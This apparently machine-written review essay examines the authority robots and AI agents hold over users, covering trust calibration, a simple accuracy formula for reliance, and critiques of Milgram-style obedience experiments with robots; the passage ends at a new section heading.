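# The authority of robots and AI agents over their users, and how to encourage calibrated distrust

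## What authority and calibrated distrust mean, and how they are measured

An artificial agent's authority over its user is the part of its power that the user accepts as legitimate. "Agent" here means a robot, chatbot or any other AI system that gives people orders, advice or information. Roboticists and psychologists have studied this authority in experiments for about twenty years, partly because agents make mistakes, and users who go along with everything will go along with those mistakes. Doubting everything would discard the good advice too, so a better aim is calibrated distrust, which means doubting an agent more where it is less reliable.

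*Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes Pearl, a robot with a synthetic voice and a touchscreen that reminded older people to take their medicine at set times. A robot like Pearl would be giving an order if it told a care home resident, "Take your tablets now." It would be giving advice if it said, "Your tablets are due, and your blood pressure tends to climb when you skip them," because the decision would stay with her.

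Obedience is doing what an authority orders, even against one's own wish. Persuasion is a change of belief, attitude or answer that a message brings about. If she doesn't want the tablets but swallows them because the robot told her to, she has obeyed. If the remark about blood pressure changes her mind, the robot has persuaded her. She may also have been about to take them anyway, in which case the robot made no difference. Influence is hard to measure because an observer who counts tablets sees the same result in all three cases. The phrasing of the message doesn't show whether she obeyed or was persuaded either, since people can obey a polite reminder, and an order can come with a convincing reason.

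People disagree about how hard such a robot should push. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a "Medication Dilemma" in which the robot has reminded a resident to take her medicine and its sensors show that she hasn't. The robot can report the lapse at once to an off-site care worker, respect her choice and accept some harm to her health, or remind her again. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), about robots that encourage residents to attend therapy, a resident's relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Every group in that study ranked the resident's autonomy above care. Yet *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) cites people who wanted a robot with far more authority, one that would get patients to take medicine they did not want. Some of them imagined it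 doing so in the doctor's voice.

### Power, authority and dominance

Social scientists have defined power in at least three ways, which *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) compares. An early definition equates power with influence, so the robot has power over the resident when it changes what she does. By this definition, if she ignores the robot's reminder, the robot had no power over her.

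Other writers define power as the capacity to influence, so the robot can have power that it never visibly exercises. This definition raises a puzzle known as target volition. Once the resident firmly resolves to ignore the robot, it can no longer influence her, so by this definition it has no power over her and she has nothing to resist.

Defining power as control over outcomes that another person values gets around the puzzle, and this version now dominates social psychology. If the robot's report determines whether a care worker comes knocking, the robot has power over the resident whether or not she gives in. (This is true however gentle its voice is.)

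Hou and colleagues nevertheless prefer to define power as a capacity when one of the parties is a robot. Control over outcomes depends on what each side values, and it is unclear that a robot values anything. Read strictly, a definition based on such control would allow robots to have power over people but never the reverse, even though people can switch robots off. The three definitions also fit together as stages. In a model that the review adapts from the psychologists Susan Fiske and Jennifer Berdahl, a source of power, such as control over a reward, produces a capacity, which leads to influence. Experimenters can vary the source and record the influence, but they have to infer the capacity. It therefore makes sense to use "power" for both the capacity to influence someone and control over outcomes that person cares about, and to treat influence as the effect.

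Authority is the legitimate kind of power, which people go along with from an inner motive because they recognise the social position behind it. A robot that blocks a corridor has power over a person trying to get past, because it controls something she wants, but it has that power even if she doesn't think it has any right to be in the way.

Dominance is a talkative, assertive and controlling manner. Hou and colleagues call it "the look of power", but a domineering robot may have no power, because it controls nothing and influences nobody, and no authority, because its listeners grant it no right to give orders. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that the review describes, people who watched videos of a human interacting with either a dominant or a submissive robot found the dominant robot less trustworthy. One possible explanation for such results is reactance, the resistance people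 put up when they feel that something threatens their freedom. However, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones.

### Where a robot's power comes from

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven proposed five bases of power between people. Hou and colleagues found robot experiments that matched each one, though most of the experimenters never used the word "power".

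*Reward power* comes from control over something the other person wants. Hashemian and colleagues tested robots that could reward people with a gift, money or a joke, and found that rewards generally increased a robot's influence.

*Coercive power* is the ability to punish, and studies of its effects conflict. Harsh language made a robot fitness coach seem less friendly but got people to exercise harder. In another experiment, a robot's punishments led people to make more mistakes, and people complied less with punishment from a robot than from a human.

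*Legitimate power* comes from social norms or a position in a hierarchy. Researchers give it to a robot by casting it as an evacuation guide, a teacher or, in studies modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter. Groom and colleagues varied it by presenting a robot as either a teacher or an assistant.

*Expert power* comes from having skill or knowledge, or from appearing to have it. Andrist and colleagues varied how much detail a robot gave and how skilfully it phrased what it said, and found that either could increase its influence. The effect of phrasing is more worrying, because fluent delivery is not evidence that the advice is right.

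*Referent power* comes from being likeable or admirable. Powers and Kiesler found that a short chin made a robot seem more sociable and made people more willing to take its advice. A male voice made the robot seem more knowledgeable, which also made people more willing to take its advice. The voice therefore gave the robot expert power, even though it had nothing to do with what the robot knew.

The bases can also interfere with one another. When Lucas and colleagues had a robot make errors, it lost influence. Friendly conversation after the error restored some of it, but the same conversation before the error could backfire.

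Hou and colleagues group legitimate, reward and coercive power together as "formal" or "position" power. For robots, it helps to split this group into formal authority, which comes from a role such as experimenter, teacher or guard, and real authority, which comes from control over decisions or over rewards and penalties, whatever the role. An experiment in Toronto manipulated both. A care robot with the title "medication supervisor" but no means of reporting anybody has only formal authority.

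The source of an agent's authority also matters. Authority is *claimed* when the agent asserts it through its tone, title or stated credentials. In 2006, Torrey and colleagues found that robots seemed more authoritative when they talked like experts and gave little background information. A robot that used the doctor's voice would also be claiming authority. Authority is *assigned* when a designer, employer, experimenter or institution gives it to the agent, as when a care home manager announces that the robot now runs the medicine round.

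Users can also create the authority themselves through *authority projection*, which means treating an agent as a superior whose permission or judgement they need. For example, a care-home resident might ask the robot whether she may sit in the garden before taking her tablets, though nobody has told her to ask. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes something milder: one resident was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it too much. This may be only courtesy, which falls short of projection, but it suggests that deference can start with the user. Softening the robot's tone or removing its title may not prevent that kind of deference.

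### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on AI advice still use the definitions from Lee and See's review, which was about autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, which for AI advice means acting on what the agent recommends. Overreliance is also an act, whatever the person's attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts computer-generated code with a security hole in it.

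Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability "overtrust". One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They call trust that falls short of capability "distrust", as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Distrust in their sense is always an error, whereas calibrated distrust means doubting the agent where it is unreliable.

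A person whose trust is correct on average can still doubt a machine in the wrong places. Lee and See therefore add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, large changes in the machine's capability produce small changes in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a care robot might be excellent at keeping time but bad at noticing that the hospital changed a prescription yesterday. A resident whose trust is highly specific would believe the robot about the time but check the dose.

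Trust can also match capability by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, an idea taken from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2020). A resident might trust the robot because it sounds like her doctor. Even if its schedule is correct every day and her trust fits its record, the record didn't produce that trust. She would go on trusting the robot if someone loaded the wrong schedule. The usual test for warranted trust is therefore to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance changes too.

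Researchers often ask people how much they trust an agent, but trust is only one influence on whether people rely on it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect use. People may also rely on a system they don't much trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The study attributes this to AI being easy to approach, while social barriers kept students from the human experts they trusted more.

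Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between people's trust in automation and their use of it, and found them quite low on average. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a questionnaire for measuring trust in such advice. Among the 146 participants whose first judgement about a medical case differed from the AI's, the only ones who could move towards its advice, trust scores correlated with reliance at 0.35. The correlation was 0.24 for an older survey about automated systems and 0.07 for a scale of people's general readiness to trust, and the latter is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. Even the TAIGHA scores account for only about 12% of the variation in reliance (the square of 0.35).

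In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, trust ratings correlated with following the AI's recommendations at 0.425 across all participants. But within the groups the paper reports separately by type of explanation, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two groups and a non-significant −0.17 in another. A pooled correlation can be positive even when the correlations within groups are negative, if the groups differ in both their average trust and how often they follow the AI. The 0.425 is therefore not a reliable basis for predicting what any one user will do.

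Even if trust ratings correlated strongly with reliance, a rise in them would not show whether users had become better at telling right advice from wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists and found that trust accounted for 5.8% of the variance in how far they moved towards the AI's advice. Those who trusted the AI more were better at switching to right advice after a wrong first answer, but worse at keeping a right first answer when the advice was wrong. (The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variance in these two measures, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%; the larger numbers look like correlation coefficients.)

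### A measure that counts right and wrong advice separately

Take a question with two options, one of them right. Let *q* be the share of the agent's advice that is right, *a* the rate at which the user follows right advice, and *b* the rate at which she follows wrong advice. She can end up with the right answer in two ways. Either the agent is right and she follows it, which happens in a share *qa* of cases, or the agent is wrong and she rejects it, which happens in a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*), since rejecting the wrong option leaves only the right one. So:

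final accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

Calibrated distrust lowers *b* while keeping *a* high, whereas blanket distrust lowers both. The following figures are invented for illustration.

| How the user treats advice | *a* | *b* | Accuracy when *q* = 0.8 | Accuracy when *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 1 | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Blanket distrust | 0.6 | 0.6 | 56% | 46% |
| Calibrated distrust | 0.95 | 0.4 | 88% | 70.5% |

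If an agent is right 80% of the time, the calibrated user scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. The indiscriminate user, who follows 60% of all advice whether it is right or wrong, scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. She would have scored 0.8 by following all of it.

When the agent is right only 30% of the time, blanket distrust changes from a harm to a help: it lifts accuracy from 30% to 46%. In general, uniform doubt pays only when the agent is wrong more than half the time. Calibrated distrust still comes out ahead at *q* = 0.3, but by much less than it seems. Someone who rejected every single piece of advice from that agent would get 70%, half a point behind the careful discriminator. (This trick depends on there being only two options. With five, knowing that one is wrong leaves four.)

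The formula also shows how a warning or interface that makes users more doubtful affects their accuracy. At *q* = 0.8, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so a percentage point lost from *a* lowers accuracy four times as much as a point taken off *b* raises it. At *q* = 0.95 the ratio is nineteen to one, so doubt must be directed more precisely at wrong advice to improve accuracy. The calibrated user in the table, with the same *a* and *b*, would then score about 93%, slightly below someone who believed everything.

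It is also not enough for overall acceptance to match overall reliability. Suppose a user knows that the agent is right 80% of the time and follows 80% of its advice, picked at random. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.8, and her accuracy is 68%. Her trust is well calibrated on average, but she gains nothing from it because she cannot tell which advice to refuse. Comparing *a* with *b* measures the specificity that Lee and See asked for.

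An experiment that reports only a fall in overreliance therefore does not show whether underreliance changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, so at least five reported the first without the second, although some of these may have measured underreliance under another name. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which combines *a* and *b* into one figure and cannot show which of them changed.

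### Why the first answer matters

The measures *a* and *b* count agreement, whether or not the agent's advice caused it. A user who ignores the agent, and who is right with probability *p*, will appear to follow right advice at a rate of *p* and wrong advice at a rate of 1 − *p*. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and facts, on 90 students who received no advice. The students averaged 47% correct, so someone with that average who never read the advice would still appear to follow wrong advice 53% of the time.

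The solution is to ask people for an answer before the advice arrives and again afterwards. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that the first answer also lets researchers compare the final result with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best result possible from combining what both knew. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis used this sequence.

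With both answers in hand, the informative cases are those where the user and the agent at first disagree. If she was wrong and the agent right, switching is correct reliance and staying put is underreliance. If she was right and the agent wrong, switching is overreliance and staying put is correct self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues, whose scheme Raees and Papangelis describe, turn these into two rates: how often people move to right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they hold on to a right first answer against wrong advice. An older way of counting would also charge the user with overreliance when she and the agent began with the same wrong answer and she kept it, although the advice may have changed nothing. (It may have made her surer of it. Jones and colleagues therefore recorded changes in confidence as well as changes of answer.)

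All of these measures apply only where there is a known right answer. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool for the shorter path. The tool answers correctly, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. The formula counts this towards *a*, as right advice properly followed, although the hiker's difficulty was working out what to ask and whether to walk on at all. Benk and Sokol object that researchers have carried trust calibration from well-defined problems to decisions where nobody can say what the right answer was. The objection seems fair, and it applies to much of what people ask chatbots about their careers and relationships. It is weaker for tablets, which have a prescribed dose and time. The formula also counts every error the same, though a double dose of heart medicine is more serious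 than a missed vitamin.

Reliance is even harder to measure in conversation. A chatbot may argue for both options, or recommend one for a bad reason, and Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts the argument but rejects the recommendation has relied on the chatbot. A long exchange may have no single moment of decision, and the agent's wording may shape how the user sees the question before she commits to an answer. Records of real chats are unstaged, but they seldom include the user's answer from before the advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such records show what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

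## Experiments in which a robot gives orders

When someone does what a robot asks, it can be hard to tell obedience from persuasion. Obedience experiments separate the two by using a task that people want to quit. The experimenter waits until a participant says she wants to stop, then tells her to go on. If she continues, she is acting against a wish she has just stated. Most such experiments with robots copy the ones the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University, so his results are the baseline for comparison.

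### What Milgram's participants did

Milgram recruited members of the public for what he described as a study of learning. Each participant played a "teacher" who read out word pairs and then tested the memory of a "learner", who was really an actor. For every mistake, the teacher had to give the learner an electric shock, stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In the standard version, the teacher could hear the learner scream in the next room. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with increasingly firm "prods".

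In that version, 25 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan beforehand had expected about one person in 800 to do so.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, though, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts would have meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) gave the maximum shock. The table shows some of the conditions.

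| What Milgram set up | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with the learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Participant reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
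| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of these conditions and found eight that independently predicted obedience. The strongest predictor was whether the experimenter gave explicit directions. Obedience fell when the experimenter was absent, when two experimenters contradicted each other, and when fellow teachers rebelled. It was also lower when the participant was physically close to the learner, knew him, or gave the shocks directly. Oddly, obedience was somewhat higher when another apparent participant, with no scientific standing, took over the experimenter's role. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result came from overlap between the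 features they coded.

A robot can easily meet several of the conditions that favoured obedience. It can stay in the room, give explicit orders and repeat them without wavering.

Milgram's experiments, the human baseline for these studies, are less reliable than their fame suggests. Many participants doubted that the shocks were real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prods. The groups were also small, so the results were noisy. When Milgram ran one condition twice, changing only the actors, obedience fell from 26 of 40 participants to 20 of 40. A difference of 15 percentage points between a robot study and a human one may therefore reflect only this kind of variation.

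### Two explanations, and what they predict for robots

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram settled on the explanation that people in front of an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they come to see themselves as its instruments and hand over responsibility for what they do. In his view, they concentrate so hard on doing the job properly that they lose sight of what it does to the victim.

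The main rival explanation, "engaged followership", is that people go on because they identify with the scientific project and think continuing is right, whatever their other worries. They still think about the learner, but the science matters more to them.

In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who give shocks stop paying attention to the victim. They put 40 male students in a virtual room with a computer-generated learner and a real experimenter. The students read out a cue word and four possible answers, with the right answer printed in capitals. Only six asked to quit. The rest kept giving "shocks" to a character who shouted, demanded to be let out and eventually fainted, but they also tried to help him by saying the right answer more loudly than the others. A control group of 20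 read the same words with no learner present and put less emphasis on the capitalised word.

Before the test, the experimenters had encouraged half the students to think of themselves as sympathetic to science and the other half to think of themselves as London students. Those who identified more with science gave more help, hesitated longer before pressing the button and felt less stressed. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues think the results refute the idea of the agentic state.

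That seems too strong. The results, along with Milgram's own descriptions of participants trembling, stuttering and groaning, are strong evidence against the idea that obedient people stop noticing the victim. But a person can notice the victim, feel awful about him and even whisper him the answer, and still think the experimenter is responsible.

If people obey an experimenter because they can pass responsibility upwards, we would expect them to obey a robot less than a human, because a robot can't take the blame. This wouldn't apply if they passed the responsibility to whoever put the robot there.

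If people obey because they believe in the research, a robot should get about as much obedience as a human, provided it represents the research equally convincingly. Its size and shape shouldn't matter much, but a study that looks pointless should reduce obedience to both robots and humans. A single obedience rate can't decide between the two explanations, because either one can be reconciled with a contrary result, the first by saying the robot was unconvincing and the second by saying participants could blame an engineer.

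### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, used tedious tasks instead of electric shocks. Two of the researchers described the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The researchers told participants that their machine-learning systems needed many examples, and asked them to change file names from ".jpg" to ".png" by hand. The session lasted up to 80 minutes, but the researchers told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014) mentions two other tasks, singing at different pitches and clicking repeatedly on an icon.

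Half the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under "Jim", a Nao robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. When somebody tried to quit, the human or robot used four prods in turn. The first was a polite request to go on because the laboratory needed more data. If that failed, the participant heard that there still wasn't enough data, then that carrying on was essential, and finally, "The experiment requires that you continue."

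Participants who still insisted on leaving could go. If a participant gave in but later tried to leave again, the prods restarted from the first. 86% of participants stayed the full 80 minutes when the human gave the orders, and 46% did when the robot gave them.

The people who stayed with Jim often argued with it, offered compromises and reminded it that they were free to go. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken, but they had carried on renaming files anyway. This behaviour fits obedience better than trust in the robot's judgement.

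If the two groups were nearly equal in size, the smallest numbers that fit these percentages are 6 of 13 people who obeyed the robot and 12 of 14 who obeyed the human. With groups that small, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 71% for the robot and from about 60% to 96% for the human. The difference would still be barely significant by the usual statistical test, so the human probably did have more authority, but "nearly half of people obey a robot" would be a very rough estimate.

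The comparison also changed several things at once. Jim was small and sounded like a child, while the human was an adult man in a lab coat. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the paper as saying that a hidden operator controlled the robot from an adjacent room, a setup known as "Wizard of Oz". The operator deliberately gave Jim a narrower range of replies than the human had when participants argued. Some of the 40-point gap may therefore reflect Jim's size, voice or conversation, and a bigger or more articulate robot might have narrowed it.

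Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) followed this up in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* with a series of experiments that compared a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. Again, about half of the participants continued a tedious task under a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed to act on its own, and they suggest that obedience may depend more on whether people see the robot as having authority. If participants had been deferring to a person they imagined at the controls, they should have obeyed an openly remote-controlled robot more than an apparently independent one. The experiments found no such difference, which is evidence against that idea, but only to the extent that they were large enough to detect one.

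*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) later compared a human and a humanoid robot supervising tedious work and found a much smaller gap. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the human. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, far more than obedience experiments usually have.

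Maj and colleagues also found that people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. An employer would care about this at least as much as the 12 points. Someone can stay at her desk as ordered while quietly neglecting the work, and a study that only records who stayed until the end would count her as fully obedient.

### A robot that orders electric shocks

Renaming files takes the participant an hour and hurts nobody. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had either a professor or a robot order participants to give electric shocks to a supposed victim in the next room. They used "obedience lite", a version of Milgram's method meant to be less harrowing. Obedience was very high in both groups of 20 people, and the researchers found no difference between the professor and the robot.

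It would be easy to conclude that people obey a robot just as readily as a professor, but groups of 20 are too small for that. Suppose that two people in each group had withdrawn, so that 18 of 20 obeyed the professor and 18 of 20 obeyed the robot. The observed rate would be 90% in both. To find out which true rates could plausibly produce 18 out of 20, one can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples:

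(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.9, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the professor's true rate were 95% and the robot's 85%, two groups of 20 would show exactly the same rate about one time in eight. Combining the two intervals gives a difference of zero, plus or minus about 21 points. An experiment would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 90% and 80%.

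An experiment in which nearly everybody obeys can also hide differences in authority. Orders mild enough that almost anyone would follow them require little authority, so a professor and a robot will get similar results even if the professor has much more. The difference would only appear with an order that many people want to refuse. In the file-renaming experiment, a large share of people refused the robot, and more people obeyed the human.

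The professor and the robot may have equal authority, but the experiment can't establish that they do. It does make it hard to believe that people simply dismiss a robot's order to hurt someone.

### Does it help to look human, or to be tall?

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on whether a robot's authority depends on its resemblance to a person. If it does, designers could control that authority by changing the robot's appearance. The robots ranged from a disc on wheels to a six-foot humanoid. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, under a coach called Alex. They could ask to move on to a test at any time, but the first four times they asked, Alex urged them to keep practising. The last prompt was "Your performance is sufficient. However, it is absolutely essential that you continue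 with practice." A fifth request ended the session, and there was no test.

Haring and colleagues ran this experiment with 60 civilians and then with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. They measured how long participants continued between their first request and their fifth. The human-likeness scores they used run from 0 to 100 and come from a database of robot appearances.

| Coach | Human-likeness score | Civilians: average minutes (group size) | Cadets: average minutes (group size) |
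|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 21.5 (20) | 27.6 (20) |
| Nao, small humanoid | 46 | 9.6 (20) | 8.8 (23) |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner | 0.4 | 9.8 (20) | 11.4 (27) |
| Baxter, about six feet tall | 27 | – | 7.8 (21) |

People practised two to three times as long under the human as under the robots. The differences between the robots were small enough to be due to chance, and Baxter's size didn't make people practise longer. Cadets, whose training stresses obedience to a chain of command, practised for about as long under a robot as civilians did.

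Half of the civilians had a coach in the room, and half saw theirs by live video. They continued for an average of 15.6 minutes with the coach present and 11.7 minutes over video. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand, so it is weak evidence. It is consistent with Milgram's finding that obedience drops when the experimenter leaves.

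Unlike Maj and colleagues, Haring and colleagues found no sign that people slacked off for the robots. People with a robot coach identified targets about as accurately as people with a human coach. Perhaps they kept up their effort because they expected a test, and practicing poorly would have hurt only themselves.

That expectation also makes the minutes hard to interpret. Someone who hears "Your performance could be improved" while the screen shows her invented scores just above the pass mark may practise more because she now believes she needs it, which would be persuasion rather than obedience. The study also had no group without a coach, so it is unknown how long people would have hesitated on their own after first asking to move on. The researchers excluded seven civilians who didn't finish within the hour, and these may have been some of the most obedient people in the study.

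*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot's height affects how far people comply with its requests. Each of 44 students did a short computer task, heard that the experiment was over, and waited for the researcher to come back with their course credits. A wheeled service table then rolled in carrying a tablet, which invited them to fill in a 300-item questionnaire. The table was 95 centimetres high for half of the students and 132 centimetres high for the other half. Students answered an average of 133 questions for the short table and 81 for the tall one, even though taller people tend to get more compliance from others.

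The paper gives the *p*-value as 0.05, but the test statistic it reports (*F* = 4.00, with 1 and 40 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.052, just on the wrong side of the usual threshold. The number of students who picked up the tablet at all was similar, 17 of 22 for the short table and 15 of 22 for the tall one. One shouldn't redesign a robot on this evidence. Still, students felt less discomfort around the short table and more often described it in positive terms, and Faber and colleagues suggest that people comply with a robotic object because they like it. That would be what French and Raven called referent power, and it would have little to do with authority. (Faber and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people complied more with a robot cast as a peer than with one cast as an authority.)

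Trying to look commanding may even backfire. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, by Chang, Rea and colleagues, describes several robots with harsh manners, including a security guard at the exit of a public building. On two Sunday afternoons the guard, a PR2 with two large arms, stood in front of the door and told people in a low voice that the exit was closed and to use the other one, 30 metres away. In a preliminary version it only spoke and held a sign, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other exit. In the main version it had no sign, but it rose up and spread its arms when people kept coming. People rated this as more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60%) complied.

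The drop could be due to chance (a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08), and the loss of the sign may have mattered as much as the added gestures. The result is compatible with reactance, in which people resist because they feel pushed around. It does not support the idea that people are more likely to obey a more menacing robot.

It is also doubtful how much of this was obedience, since "This exit is closed" is information rather than an order. A visitor who believes it and walks 30 metres to the other door is being sensible, and she might have done the same if she had read it on a handwritten note.

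### Did people obey the robot or the university?

The main objection to all the laboratory studies is that participants were obeying the researchers rather than the robot. They had come to a university and agreed to take part in research, and a researcher had put the robot in charge and stayed just outside the door. Chang and colleagues make this point about earlier experiments in which a robot acted as experimenter or coach, since a human always had to introduce it in that role first.

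The prods in the file-renaming experiment support the objection. "We need more data" and "The experiment requires that you continue" appeal to the research, and "we" refers to the laboratory. Cormier and colleagues noted that participants might attribute the robot's authority to a person. Engaged followership also predicts that people who want to help science will accept instructions from an unusual source such as a robot.

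One version of the objection is that the prestige of a university does the work. Milgram tested something like this when he repeated his experiment in a dingy office in the industrial city of Bridgeport. There, 19 of 40 people went to 450 volts, against 26 of 40 in the matching condition at Yale. Textbooks often present the drop as proof that a prestigious setting increases obedience. But it is hardly bigger than the drop to 20 of 40 that followed the change of actors at Yale, and when Haslam and colleagues took the other features into account, the setting had no detectable effect. (A modest effect could have escaped them, since only 40 people took part in Bridgeport.)

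A version of the objection remains, because the Bridgeport participants still thought they were helping with a scientific study. Perhaps people will obey any person or machine that represents a research project, even in a shabby building.

The project doesn't fully explain why participants obeyed, however, because it also mattered who gave the orders. Cormier and colleagues used the same task, prods and laboratory for both experimenters, and 86% of participants obeyed the human, compared with 46% for the robot. Haring and colleagues also found a large gap, in two separate samples. So at least part of the human experimenter's authority was his own, or came from the way people treat other humans.

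This doesn't show that the robot had any authority of its own. Perhaps the project accounts for the whole 46%, and the four prods printed on a sheet of paper would have worked just as well. In Milgram's experiment, 37.5% of people went to 450 volts when the instructions were recorded and no experimenter was in the room. None of the robot studies described here compared the robot with a recording or with text on a screen, although Haring and colleagues recommend testing a voice without a body, and a group with no coach.

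Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Most people obeyed the security robot even though no researcher introduced it, but it asked for very little and was standing in front of the door. Chang and colleagues cite a robot that people ignored when it asked them to keep a safe distance from one another, and reports of children abusing a robot that made requests of them. They also describe a patrolling robot that guarded food. About 90% of people were aware of it, and it discouraged them from helping themselves, but it was less effective than a human who sat there quietly. A robot seems to have much less authority over people when nobody vouches for it, although these tasks differ too much from renaming files for a direct comparison.

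Chang and colleagues tried to create a robot that would seem authoritative without an introduction. In an online study, 942 people watched videos of a humanoid robot that conversed freely, paused for irregular lengths of time, moved at varying speeds and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them. Viewers complied with more of its requests but rated it as having less authority. If authority is power that people accept as legitimate, this robot gained influence without gaining authority, which measuring compliance alone would not have shown. Its influence may also have depended on the idea of a human behind it, since Chang and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because they might make people suspect that a person was controlling or watching through the robot.

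An experiment would have to vary the robot's authority and the institution's independently to separate their effects. Participants could do the file-renaming task and get the same four prods from a human, a robot or plain text on a screen. The researcher would tell half of each group that the messenger was in charge of the session. She would tell the other half: "This is another laboratory's demonstration. It may ask you to continue, but that isn't part of our study, and we already have enough data."

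If nearly everyone quit when the robot was disowned, its authority came from the researcher. If many stayed, and more than stayed for disowned text, the robot had some influence of its own. If the robot kept no more people than text did, even with the researcher's backing, its body and voice added nothing. Another group should hear only a neutral "Would you like to stop now?" when they try to quit, because some people would change their minds without any pressure.

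Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. If 46% of people stay when the endorsed robot tells them to and 26% when the disowned one does, an experiment needs about 86 people in each group, or roughly 600 for all seven groups, to detect the difference four times out of five. Testing whether being disowned reduces obedience to the robot by 20 percentage points more than obedience to the human would take about twice as many per group. A smaller experiment could borrow Milgram's idea of conflicting orders, with a researcher saying "You can stop" while the robot insists that the participant continue. When Milgram had two human experimenters disagree, only 4 of 20 people went on to the end.

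## Experiments in which a robot gives advice as a superior or as a peer

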